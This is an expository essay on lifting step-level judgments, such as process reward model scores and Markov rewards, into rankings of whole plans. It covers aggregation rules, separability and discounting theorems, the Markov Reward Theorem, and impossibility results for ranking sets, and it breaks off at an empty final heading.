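# Can judgments of single steps be turned into a coherent ranking of whole plans?

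## What it means to rank plans by their steps

Ranking plans by their steps means using evaluations of single steps to work out which of several plans is best. The problem belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and to a smaller field between economics and computer science that studies how to rank sets of objects. It is also common in machine learning. For example, engineers who train language models to solve mathematics problems often have a score for every line of a solution and must use those scores to decide which of many solutions to keep.

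A *step* is one action in one state, or one stage of a written chain of reasoning. A *plan* is a course of action with several steps, and a *trajectory* is the sequence that results from carrying it out. A *step judgment* evaluates a single step with a rank, a grade or a number. *Lifting* means deriving a ranking of plans from judgments of their steps. The term comes from work on ranking sets. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Maly, 2021) explains that the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of objects, so nobody can state a full preference over all of them. The number of possible plans likewise grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ten possible actions at each of six steps make a million plans, but only sixty step judgments are needed if each action's score doesn't depend on the other actions in the plan.

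When the judgments are numbers, the usual tool for lifting is an *aggregation rule*, a function that turns a plan's step scores into one score. The sum and the minimum are both aggregation rules.

### Rewards, returns and step scores

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its standard model, the *Markov decision process*, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing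 an action in each situation, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". Unlike a fixed list of actions, a policy can respond when someone leaves a window open and the room cools.

A reward is a *Markov reward* if it depends only on the current state and action and not on earlier history. (Some definitions, including the one that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use, also let it depend on the next state.) The thermostat's reward at 69°F is 1 whether the room warmed up smoothly or swung about all morning. The *return* is the sum of a trajectory's rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

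G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4 give a return of 5 without discounting and a return of 2 with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The conjecture that maximizing the expected sum of rewards can capture every goal is known as the reward hypothesis. But Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preference over behaviour that it stands for, and only once somebody has settled how rewards combine over time. Adding rewards is therefore a choice, even though it is the default in reinforcement learning.

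A language model's written solution is a trajectory too, and each stage of the reasoning is a step. An *outcome reward* is a single score for the finished trajectory or its final result, usually based on whether the final answer is correct. The score is reliable if the checker is, but *VeriGate* (2026) notes that it gives no direct information about which intermediate steps helped. A *process reward model* scores each step instead. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a solution of k steps and returns k numbers between 0 and 1. Steps are larger for AI agents that use tools. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which deals with agents that analyse data, one step consists of a thought, an action and the resulting observation.

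A grader can also assess the process without scoring steps. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model grades a software agent's completed run against a list of weighted criteria. Two failed runs can receive different grades, for example when one came closer to the faulty part of the code.

The simplest use of these scores is *best-of-N selection*, which means sampling N answers to the same question and keeping the one with the highest score. The model that wrote the answers doesn't change. An outcome reward is a single number per answer, so answers can be compared directly, but a process reward model gives a list of numbers per answer, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule to combine them into one.

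### Three plans and four rules

Suppose a process reward model has scored the steps of three plans for solving the same problem. Plan A starts with a doubtful step and then goes well, plan B is even throughout, and plan C has three good steps and a weaker fourth.

| Plan | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.3 | **0.405** | 0.5 | **0.9** |
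| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.343 | **0.7** | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | **3.0** | 0.307 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Plan C ranks first by the sum of the step scores, A by the product or the last score, and B by the minimum. Each plan therefore comes first under at least one rule, even though everyone agrees on the step scores.

Much of the disagreement comes from C's fourth step. Without it, C would score (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and lead under the sum (2.4), the product (0.512) and the minimum (0.8). The extra step adds 0.6 to the sum but cuts the product by 40 percent. When scores are between 0 and 1, every added step raises the sum and lowers the product, regardless of how good the step is. The mean corrects for length and gives yet another order, with A at 0.77, C at 0.75 and B at 0.70.

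All of these rules are in current use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) scores a solution by the product of its step scores for models that classify steps as right or wrong, and by the minimum for models with real-valued scores. It justifies both choices by consistency with earlier papers, which is a weak reason for a choice that can change which answer ranks highest. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the score of the final step. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* names the sum and the mean as typical, and Lambert adds a weighted sum that favours later steps.

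### What coherence requires

A coherent ranking of plans must be transitive, respect the step judgments, and agree with the choices the agent makes along the way.

*Transitivity* means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A *complete ranking* is a transitive ranking in which any two items can be compared, with ties allowed. Any rule that gives each plan one number produces a complete ranking, because numbers are ordered this way. Every score column in the table therefore gives a complete ranking, so we can't use transitivity to choose between them.

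When people judge steps pair by pair, their preferences can conflict with their judgment of the whole plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1000. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each step up to staying put. But at setting 1000 he would be in excruciating pain, and he prefers setting 0 without the money to setting 1000 with it. No transitive ranking can include both this preference and his preferences for all thousand steps.

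*Respect for the step judgments* has weaker and stronger forms. At the least, one-step plans should rank as their steps do, which Maly calls the extension rule in the case of sets. Also, when two plans differ in a single step, the plan with the better step should not rank lower. All four rules in the table satisfy this condition, though the minimum and the last score often produce ties. For example, raising A's second step from 0.9 to 1 changes neither. The study of sets provides two stronger conditions. *Dominance* requires that adding an item better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. *Independence* requires that adding the same new item to two sets never reverses a strict preference between them. When dominance is applied to plans, the sum violates its second half, since C's weak fourth step improves C, and the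 product violates its first half. Impossibility theorems show that dominance and independence cannot both hold in a complete ranking of all the non-empty sets that six or more objects can form.

*Agreement over time* means that the plan that ranks first at the start is still the one to follow at its later steps, as long as nothing new has been learned. People often fail at this through impatience. Someone plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes close, prefers to spend a little more. An aggregation rule can produce the same reversal without impatience. Suppose a first step scores 0.5, and the plan can then finish with either a single step of 0.9 or two steps of 0.9 and 0.8. At the start, the longer plan has the better mean, 0.73 against 0.70. After the first step, the shorter ending has the better mean over the remaining steps, 0.90 against 0.85. A person who applies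 the mean both times will abandon the original plan without having learned anything. The sum avoids this reversal because the step already taken adds the same amount to both options.

Whether rationality also requires completeness is more contentious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers think it does not, since a person may have no view on how two very different options compare. But such gaps can allow a series of reasonable choices to leave a person worse off. In John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and they are not equally good either. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and may reasonably turn back at its foot. Together, these choices leave him worse off than if he had stayed at home, because the trust between father and son is already damaged.

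### Kinds of step judgment

The conclusions a step judgment can support depend first on whether it is a rank or a number. A rank records only which of two things is better, so any relabelling that keeps the order represents it equally well. If the scores in the table were only ranks, we could replace every 0.9 with 2, and plan A's sum would become 4.5, ahead of C's 3.0. Ranking the plans by their minimum score or by their last score gives the same order under every such relabelling.

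Decision theorists use lotteries to assign numbers that show how far apart options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. This doesn't matter for comparing lotteries, but the choice of zero point matters when adding up the steps of plans with different lengths. Subtracting 0.8 from every score in the table leaves all distances intact but changes the sums to −0.1 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.2 for C, so plan A now ranks first. Adding scores therefore also requires specifying what kind of step is worth zero.

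Judging an action is different from judging a state. A chess player can make a blunder and still be winning, or find the best move in a lost position. In reinforcement learning, a forecast from a state is called a *value function*, and it gives the expected return from that state onwards. The term "process reward model" covers both kinds of judgment, as a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges. Some researchers use it for a model that estimates whether a step is correct, others for one that estimates the chance that the partial solution will end in a correct answer. The difference matters when combining scores across steps, because a forecast at the last step already takes the earlier steps into account. For that reason, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) advises against multiplying forecasts together.

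Results may also be certain or uncertain. If every action has one known result, a plan produces one trajectory. Otherwise, it produces several possible trajectories, each with a probability, and the standard approach is to rank plans by their expected return, the average return weighted by those probabilities. If the return is the sum of the step scores, averaging each step's score and then adding gives the same result as adding first and then averaging. If the return is the minimum step score, the order can change the result. Suppose a plan is equally likely to produce step scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1). The average score at each step is 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5, but each trajectory has a minimum of 0, so the average of the minimums is 0.

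Uncertainty also changes which conditions are reasonable. Maly distinguishes a bundle of things that a person receives together from a set of possible results, only one of which will occur. Independence is more natural for bundles and dominance for sets of possible results. A plan's steps form a bundle because the agent goes through all of them, while the trajectories that might follow from an uncertain plan are possible results.

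### Four views and five questions

There are four views on how to turn judgments of steps into a ranking of plans, and some of them are compatible. For example, a person can hold that ranks are not enough and go on to add numbers.

- **Add the step values.** A plan is worth the sum of the values of its steps, with later ones possibly discounted.
- **Ranks alone are not enough.** An ordering of steps, without further information, does not in general fix a coherent and complete ranking of plans.
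- **Use another rule.** Step scores can rank plans, but through the product, the minimum, the last score or some other rule that fits what the scores measure.
- **Judge the whole first.** The proper objects of rational choice are plans, as Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, argues, and an action is rational only because a rationally chosen plan prescribes it.

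They part on five questions:

1. Does the worth of a step depend on the rest of the plan?
2. What do step scores measure?
3. Is there a coherent ranking of plans that have no last step?
4. Can an observer who sees only verdicts on whole plans recover the values of the steps?
5. What happens when engineers train a model on combined step scores?

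## The view that a plan is worth the sum of its steps

The strongest argument for adding step values comes from a group of theorems. They show that if a ranking of whole plans meets a few conditions, we can assign each step a value so that the sums reproduce the ranking exactly, even if nobody had addition in mind when ranking the plans. The additive view is therefore as plausible as those conditions.

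### Separable rankings

The main condition is *separability*, which means that a preference between two plans does not depend on the steps they share. Suppose a team must design, build and test a product. It prefers a slow design with a quick build to a quick design with a slow build when both plans end with the same short test. Under separability, it must have the same preference when both plans end with the same long test. Sums always satisfy separability because a shared step adds the same amount to both plans. Ranking plans by their lowest step score can violate it. For example, a plan with step scores of (0.7, 0.7) beats one with (0.5, 0.9) under this rule, but the plans tie if both also contain a step that scores 0.3.

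The converse is less obvious. The economist Gérard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, proved it in 1960, and Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives an exact statement. Take plans of n steps, of which at least three matter to the ranking, and let the options at each step vary continuously. The ranking of plans is then complete, continuous and separable if and only if there are continuous functions V₁, …, Vₙ such that plans rank by

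V(x) = V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ).

A ranking is continuous if a plan that is strictly better than another stays better after any small enough change to either. The step values are unique apart from their common unit and their zero points, so a ranking of plans, without any lotteries, is enough to give step values with meaningful distances. These distances come from trade-offs. If a better design exactly makes up for a worse build, the gain and the loss are the same size.

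The values being added can differ from the scores a grader gave. For example, ranking plans with the same number of steps by the product of their positive scores is also separable, with the logarithms of the scores as the step values.

With only two steps, separability does not guarantee that plans can be ranked by adding up step values. Suppose the team ranks two-step plans by the sum of both scores plus the smaller score, as a bonus for balance. Plans (5, 1) and (2, 3) tie at 7, and plans (2, 4) and (6, 1) tie at 8. If additive step values V and W existed, the ties would mean that V(5) + W(1) = V(2) + W(3) and V(2) + W(4) = V(6) + W(1). Adding the two equations and cancelling gives V(5) + W(4) = V(6) + W(3), so (5, 4) and (6, 3) should tie, but (5, 4) gets 13 and (6, 3) gets 12. Two-step rankings therefore need an extra condition, the Thomsen condition, which rules out this pattern. With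 a third step, separability alone rules out the bonus. If both plans add a third step of 9, (5, 4) still beats (6, 3), but if both add a 0, they tie.

A ten-step plan has 1,022 groups of steps to check for separability, not counting the empty group and the whole plan. William Gorman showed in 1968 that far fewer checks are enough. When two separable groups overlap, their union, the steps they share and the steps they don't share are separable too. So if the nine pairs of neighbouring steps are separable, all 1,022 groups are.

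Some plans do not meet the theorems' assumptions. Gonzales points out that the standard theories of additive utility rule out discrete components, but an AI agent's steps are usually discrete, since it calls either one tool or another. Exact conditions exist for finite sets of options, but Wakker notes that they form an infinite list, so there is no straightforward way to test them. Debreu's theorem also assumes that any first step can be combined with any second step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, object that many combinations of steps are impossible in practice. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, extended the result to open connected subsets of the full set of combinations, but the legal move sequences of a board game do not form such a subset. Lotteries avoid both problems because probabilities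 vary continuously even when steps do not.

### A constant discount factor

Debreu's functions V₁, V₂ and so on may have nothing in common. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, used a condition that relates them. Under *stationarity*, a preference between two plans stays the same if we drop a shared first step and move everything else one period earlier. Koopmans showed that stationarity and a few other postulates imply impatience for broad classes of plans.

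The proof that Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give for a constant discount factor goes roughly as follows. Assume that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later ones. By stationarity, the same holds for periods 2 and 3, for periods 3 and 4, and so on. Gorman's result extends this to every group of periods, so plans rank by V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …. Now put the same first step in front of every plan. Everything moves back one period, and by stationarity V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + V₄(x₃) + … must rank the plans as before. Because step values are unique up to unit and zero point, each function must equal the previous one times a fixed number ρ, apart from a constant that we can ignore. If u stands for V₁, a plan is worth

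u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

This is the discounted return of reinforcement learning, with ρ in place of γ. Koopmans studied plans without a last step, for which ρ must also be below 1.

Other discount schedules break stationarity. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 for three periods, a reward of 10 now beats a reward of 15 one period later, by 10 to 7.5. If the same first step is added before both, delaying each reward by one period, the 15 beats the 10, by 6 to 5. People often have preferences like these, and Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity empirically the most critical condition in Koopmans's model. Its violations led economists to develop models of hyperbolic discounting. These violations count against the additive view as a description of people, but much less against it as a standard for good plans, since a person who applies such weights afresh each period will keep abandoning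 earlier plans.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is a more ambitious version of the additive view. It says that every goal can be captured as maximizing an expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what conditions a goal must meet to be captured this way.

They start from preferences between lotteries over finite histories. A history is a sequence of transitions. Each transition t is a step, consisting of one observation and the action that follows it. The history t·h begins with t and continues with h.

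Four of their five axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. *Completeness* requires that any two lotteries can be ranked, though they may tie. *Transitivity* is the same condition as for plans. *Independence* here concerns lotteries, not sets. If A is at least as good as B, then a coin flip between A and C must be at least as good as the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin, and the reverse must hold too. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should therefore prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails". *Continuity* requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

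Together, these axioms give every history a utility u and rank lotteries by expected utility. In a sense, this already makes the value of a plan a sum. We can define a step's reward as the amount it raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But a step's reward can depend on everything that came before it, so we have to know the utility of the whole history before we can work out the reward.

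The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, makes it possible to score a step without its history. It requires that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. (If an early step reverses which later step is better, no such factor exists, and no Markov reward expresses the goal.) Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries:

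- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin flips. Suppose a step has r(t) = 2 and two histories have u(h₁) = 5 and u(h₂) = 1. If t comes before the better history, the possible results are 2 + 5 = 7 and 1, which average 4. If t comes before the worse history, they are 2 + 1 = 3 and 5, which also average 4. The step has a 50 percent chance of happening in each lottery, and which history it delays makes no difference. When γ(t) = 0.5, the step has a 2/3 chance of happening in each lottery, and both lotteries are worth 10/3.

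The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that expected utility represents the preferences, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Let r(t) be the utility of the history that contains only t. The main part of the proof applies the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B. Multiplying out the probabilities gives u(t·h) + γ(t)·0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula.

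The discount γ may differ from step to step, so the formula covers several standard objectives. If γ is always 1, it gives the plain sum. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 0 gives no weight to anything that follows, as at the end of a game. The preferences determine which case applies. If a step is worth 2 by itself and 3 when it happens twice in a row, then 2 + 2γ = 3 and its discount is 0.5.

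The theorem also reduces the work of turning judgments of single steps into a ranking of whole plans. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that constructs the rewards and discounts by comparing single transitions, each transition repeated twice, and lotteries over these. The work grows with the number of possible transitions rather than the much larger number of plans.

Two earlier papers laid the groundwork. One of them, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), added three axioms to the four of expected utility. The most important is *dynamic consistency*, which requires an agent to rank the ways to continue after an action the same before and after choosing that action. Pitis derived a formula like the one above, except that the discount can exceed 1 at some steps as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less.

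To show that a single fixed discount is too restrictive, Pitis describes a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The walker can jump down but never climb back, and Pitis also assigns values to some routes with jumps. These preferences do not seem irrational, but with a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis also proved that rewards with a fixed discount can always reproduce the best policy and its value, even when they rank inferior policies in the wrong order. An agent that only needs the best plan can therefore use a simpler reward than one that must rank all plans.

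Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh added just one axiom to the four of expected utility, and compared three candidates of increasing strength:

| Condition on preferences | Rough meaning | Value of step t followed by h |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past does not affect how possible futures compare | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 |
| Additivity | One can improve each part without looking at the others | r(t) + u(h) |
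| Path-obliviousness | Only the start and end states matter | φ(end) − φ(start) |

Here m is a multiplier that may exceed 1, and φ assigns a number to each state. Chess fits the last row because only the result counts, but gymnastics doesn't because judges score the whole routine. Memorylessness is a natural assumption for many tasks, but the plain sum requires additivity, which is much stronger. Given the four axioms of expected utility, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ may be any non-negative number, and to additivity if γ is always 1.

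### Calculating from the last step

Sums also have a practical advantage. If plans rank by discounted sums, an agent can find the best one by working backwards. It first finds the best final action in each state, then the best action one step earlier, and so on. At each stage it only needs the value V(s) of the best continuation from each state s:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)],

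where s′ is the state that follows. (If the next state is uncertain, its expected value takes the place of V(s′).) Suppose two roads lead to the same junction, one worth 2 and the other 3, and the routes onwards from there are worth 1, 4 and 6. The route worth 6 is best whichever road the traveller took, so nobody has to compare all six combinations. For the million plans that ten actions at each of six steps make possible, working backwards takes at most 600 evaluations if there are ten possible states at each stage.

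The same property keeps later choices consistent with the plan. When the traveller reaches the junction, the road already travelled adds the same value to every remaining route, so it cannot change their order. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if every policy has a well-defined value, then under memorylessness some optimal policy depends only on the current state. With the mean, the best ending can change once the first step is over, as it did with the earlier scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8.

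But backward calculation doesn't require a sum. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies plans of fixed length for a person whose tastes and attitudes to risk depend on the past, such as a consumer with changing habits. Haskell shows that if the preferences are complete, continuous and dynamically consistent, and meet some further conditions, backward calculation works when the state includes a memory of whatever in the past still matters to them. The paper also identifies the smallest memory that is enough. The practical argument for sums is strong against rules like the mean, under which the best plan at the start can stop being the best halfway through, but weaker against other recursive rules. The main advantage of sums over those rules is that they need no memory beyond the current state.

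### The zero point and the length of plans

If all plans have the same number of steps, the zero point of the step-value scale doesn't matter. With five-step plans, adding 1 to the value of every step adds 5 to each total and leaves the order unchanged. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that the same is true of Koopmans's endless plans, where we can add any constant to u.

When plans differ in length, the zero point can decide the ranking. Adding 1 to every step's score adds 3 to the total of a three-step plan and 10 to that of a ten-step plan. Any step that scores above zero raises a plan's total, even if the step is bad. Suppose a process reward model scores three good steps in one plan at 0.9 each and ten poor steps in another at 0.3 each. The totals are 2.7 and 3.0, so the plan with poor steps ranks first. If we treat 0.5 as neutral and subtract it from every score, the totals become 1.2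 and −2.0. For these scores, any neutral point above about 0.04 ranks the shorter plan first.

Discounting reduces this effect but does not remove it. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every step raises the total for a three-step plan by 2.71 and for a ten-step plan by 6.51. If stopping brings no reward, an agent that can choose when to stop will always continue when every available step has a positive reward, and will stop as soon as it can when every step has a negative one.

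The Markov Reward Theorem determines rewards uniquely except for their unit, so it also fixes their zero point. The empty history has utility 0, so a step has a positive reward exactly when taking it and then stopping is better than stopping immediately. This is a practical test for where to put the zero, but the scores of process reward models were not designed to pass it. If a model estimates that a line of algebra is correct with probability 0.3, we don't know whether the solution would be better without that line. The theorem does not justify adding such scores across solutions of different lengths until someone has chosen a neutral score and can defend it.

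Philosophers face the same problem when they compare populations of different sizes. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) explain in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that additive theories of value generally give great importance to large changes in population size. Critical-level theories, which they count as additive, set a level of wellbeing above which an extra life makes the world better. This level plays the same role for lives as the neutral score does for steps.

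### Objections to the axioms

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and that this is not always appropriate. Their main example is completeness. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that there may be no common scale for comparing a walk on the beach with a breakfast. Bowling and colleagues had already noted, when they introduced the axiom, that indifference is not the same as having no preference. They also pointed to Robert Aumann's 1962 version of the theory, which does not assume completeness.

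A weaker form of the additive view can allow for incomparability. Someone might give each step one value for happiness and another for justice, add up each separately, and prefer a plan only when it does better on both. This leaves many pairs of plans unranked. An agent that must act will still choose one plan from such a pair, so the designer needs some other way to settle those cases.

Continuity fails if one aim has absolute priority, for example if no gain in speed could justify any added risk to life. A single sum cannot express such a priority, but a list of rewards in order of priority can. The usual reply is that very few priorities are absolute when the probabilities are small enough, since even people who put safety first drive to the shops. This reply is convincing for most everyday goals, but it doesn't help a designer who wants a strict priority.

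Independence conflicts with goals that set a limit on an average. Suppose a delivery company wants the fastest service whose average energy use is at most 10 units. Plan A has a speed of 5 and uses 10 units, plan B has a speed of 8 and uses 14, and plan C has a speed of 1 and uses 4. The company prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose it flips a coin to choose between A and C, or between B and C. Both mixtures stay within the limit, averaging 7 and 9 units, but the one with B is faster, with an average speed of 4.5 against 3. The company therefore prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence because both mixtures contain the same share of C. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the theorem does not cover such goals.

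Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also cite the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Both options in the first choice include an 89 percent chance of $1 million, and both options in the second include an 89 percent chance of nothing. Independence requires people to ignore the shared part, so they should take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

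Bowling and colleagues defend independence by appealing to one of its consequences, *sequential consistency*, which says that the best way to continue from a point should not depend on whether reaching that point was certain or merely possible. Suppose there is an 11 percent chance of reaching a point where one can take $1 million or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Seen from the start, this is the Allais choice between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so many people would plan to gamble. If they reach that point and take the certain million, they abandon their plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. This is a problem for an agent that must carry out plans. But sequential consistency is weaker than independence, so the argument does not rule out every alternative to independence.

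Some goals that involve risk can be expressed as a sum of rewards if the state includes more information. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, the total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the second policy, which requires remembering the first reward. No Markov reward on the original states can make that policy the only best one, but a Markov reward can do so if the state also records the first reward.

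The theorem also depends on how preferences between histories carry over to policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, after some number of steps, its histories are always at least as good. Abel and Ho point out that this allows the verdict to change back and forth for a long time before it settles, and that it is only one of several natural choices. They also cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a range. If the target is between 4 and 6, a step that adds 2 is good when the total is 3 and bad when it is 5. An agent can pursue such a goal by tracking the running total, but the step no longer has a single value to add in every plan.

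## The view that ranks of steps are not enough

The additive theorems start with a ranking of whole plans and derive values for the steps. Lifting goes the other way, from steps to plans, and often starts with only a ranking of the steps. A reviewer may be sure that one line of a proof is better than another but unable to say how much better. Ranking whole plans therefore requires further information.

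Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, illustrates the gap with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the first programme when told how many will survive and the second when told how many will die, although in both cases they rank 600 survivors above 200 and 200 above none. Chang suggests that people switch lifting rules, comparing the programmes' worst outcomes (200 survivors against 0) when they think about survival and the best outcomes (200 against 600) when they think about death.

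This is debatable as psychology. Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by how people value gains and losses, and a rule based only on the extremes leaves out the probabilities. But Chang also proves that a change of lifting rule cannot in general be reduced to a change in the ranking of single outcomes. The rule is a separate input, and Chang lists 18 common ones. The list could be narrowed by setting conditions that any sensible rule should meet, but two short theorems show that, for sets of objects, some very plausible conditions exclude every rule.

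### Two impossibility theorems

If the objects are numbered so that a higher number is better, dominance makes {1, 2} better than {1}, because 2 is better than everything in {1}, and makes {2, 3} worse than {3}. When the same new object is added to two sets, independence requires only that their ranking not reverse. *Strict independence* requires the better set to stay strictly better, so the two sets cannot become tied.

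Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik proved in 1984 that dominance and strict independence conflict whenever there are at least three objects. Since {1, 2} is better than {1}, adding 3 to both makes {1, 2, 3} better than {1, 3}. Since {3} is better than {2, 3}, adding 1 to both makes {1, 3} better than {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first conclusion. The proof uses neither transitivity nor completeness, so leaving some pairs of sets unranked does not remove the conflict.

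With ordinary independence, the same argument gives only a tie between {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg, also in 1984, showed that every set ties with the pair of its best and worst members. If we remove the best object from a set of three or more, the remaining set is better than its worst member alone, because we can build it from that member by adding better and better objects. When we add the best object back to both, independence implies that the whole set is at least as good as the pair. If we remove the worst object instead, the same reasoning shows that the pair is at least as good as the whole set. With a hundred objects, {1, 2, 3, 100} therefore ties with {1, 98, 99, 100}.

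That is already hard to accept, and six objects are enough for a contradiction. The proof, which Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, set out in full, compares {3} with {2, 5}. In a complete ranking there are two cases:

- Suppose {3} is at least as good as {2, 5}. By dominance {4} is better than {3}, so it is also better than {2, 5}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}, which ties with {1, 5}. But {1, 4} ties with {1, 2, 3, 4}, and {1, 5} ties with {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. By dominance the larger set is better, because 5 beats everything in the smaller one.
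- Suppose {2, 5} is better than {3}. Adding 6 to both makes {2, 5, 6}, which ties with {2, 6}, at least as good as {3, 6}. But {2, 6} ties with {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and {3, 6} ties with {3, 4, 5, 6}. By dominance the set with the extra 2 is worse.

Both cases fail, which completes the proof.

### Which plans the theorems cover

How much this matters for plans depends on what the sets represent. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in a survey also called *Ranking Sets of Objects*, point out that knowing x is better than y settles very little about how to rank the set {x, y}. If chance will pick one of the two, {x, y} belongs between {x} and {y}. If a person will receive both, {x, y} comes first when both are desirable and last when both are undesirable. If the person may pick one, {x, y} is as good as {x}.

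The theorems apply directly when a plan is a set of possible outcomes and nobody can assign probabilities to them. Suppose an engineer must choose between patching a server and rebuilding it, and knows the possible outcomes of each plan but not their likelihood. Adding a possible outcome worse than all the others should count against a plan, as dominance requires. Adding the same new outcome to both plans should not reverse the engineer's preference, as independence requires.

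With even rough probabilities, the engineer can compare averages and has a reason to give up independence. If all members of a set are equally likely and each number is also a value, {5} averages 5 and {3, 4, 6} averages 4.3. Adding a 1 to both sets changes the averages to 3 and 3.5, which reverses the order. The reversal is not irrational, because the bad outcome, 1, has a one-in-two chance in the first set and a one-in-four chance in the second.

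The theorems are much weaker evidence about plans whose steps are all carried out. Kannai and Peleg credit Peter Fishburn with observing that dominance tends to rule out rankings by total goodness, and independence those by average goodness. Someone who ranks plans by the total goodness of their steps therefore has no reason to accept dominance. The theorems also rank sets, which leave out the order of the steps and cannot contain the same step twice.

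Maly describes an exception where both conditions are attractive even for things that come together. All members of an elected committee serve, but people may not know in advance how much influence each will have. In some research plans, too, every step will happen, but nobody can tell which steps the result will depend on. The conflict between the conditions is a real difficulty for such plans.

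### Ways around the theorems

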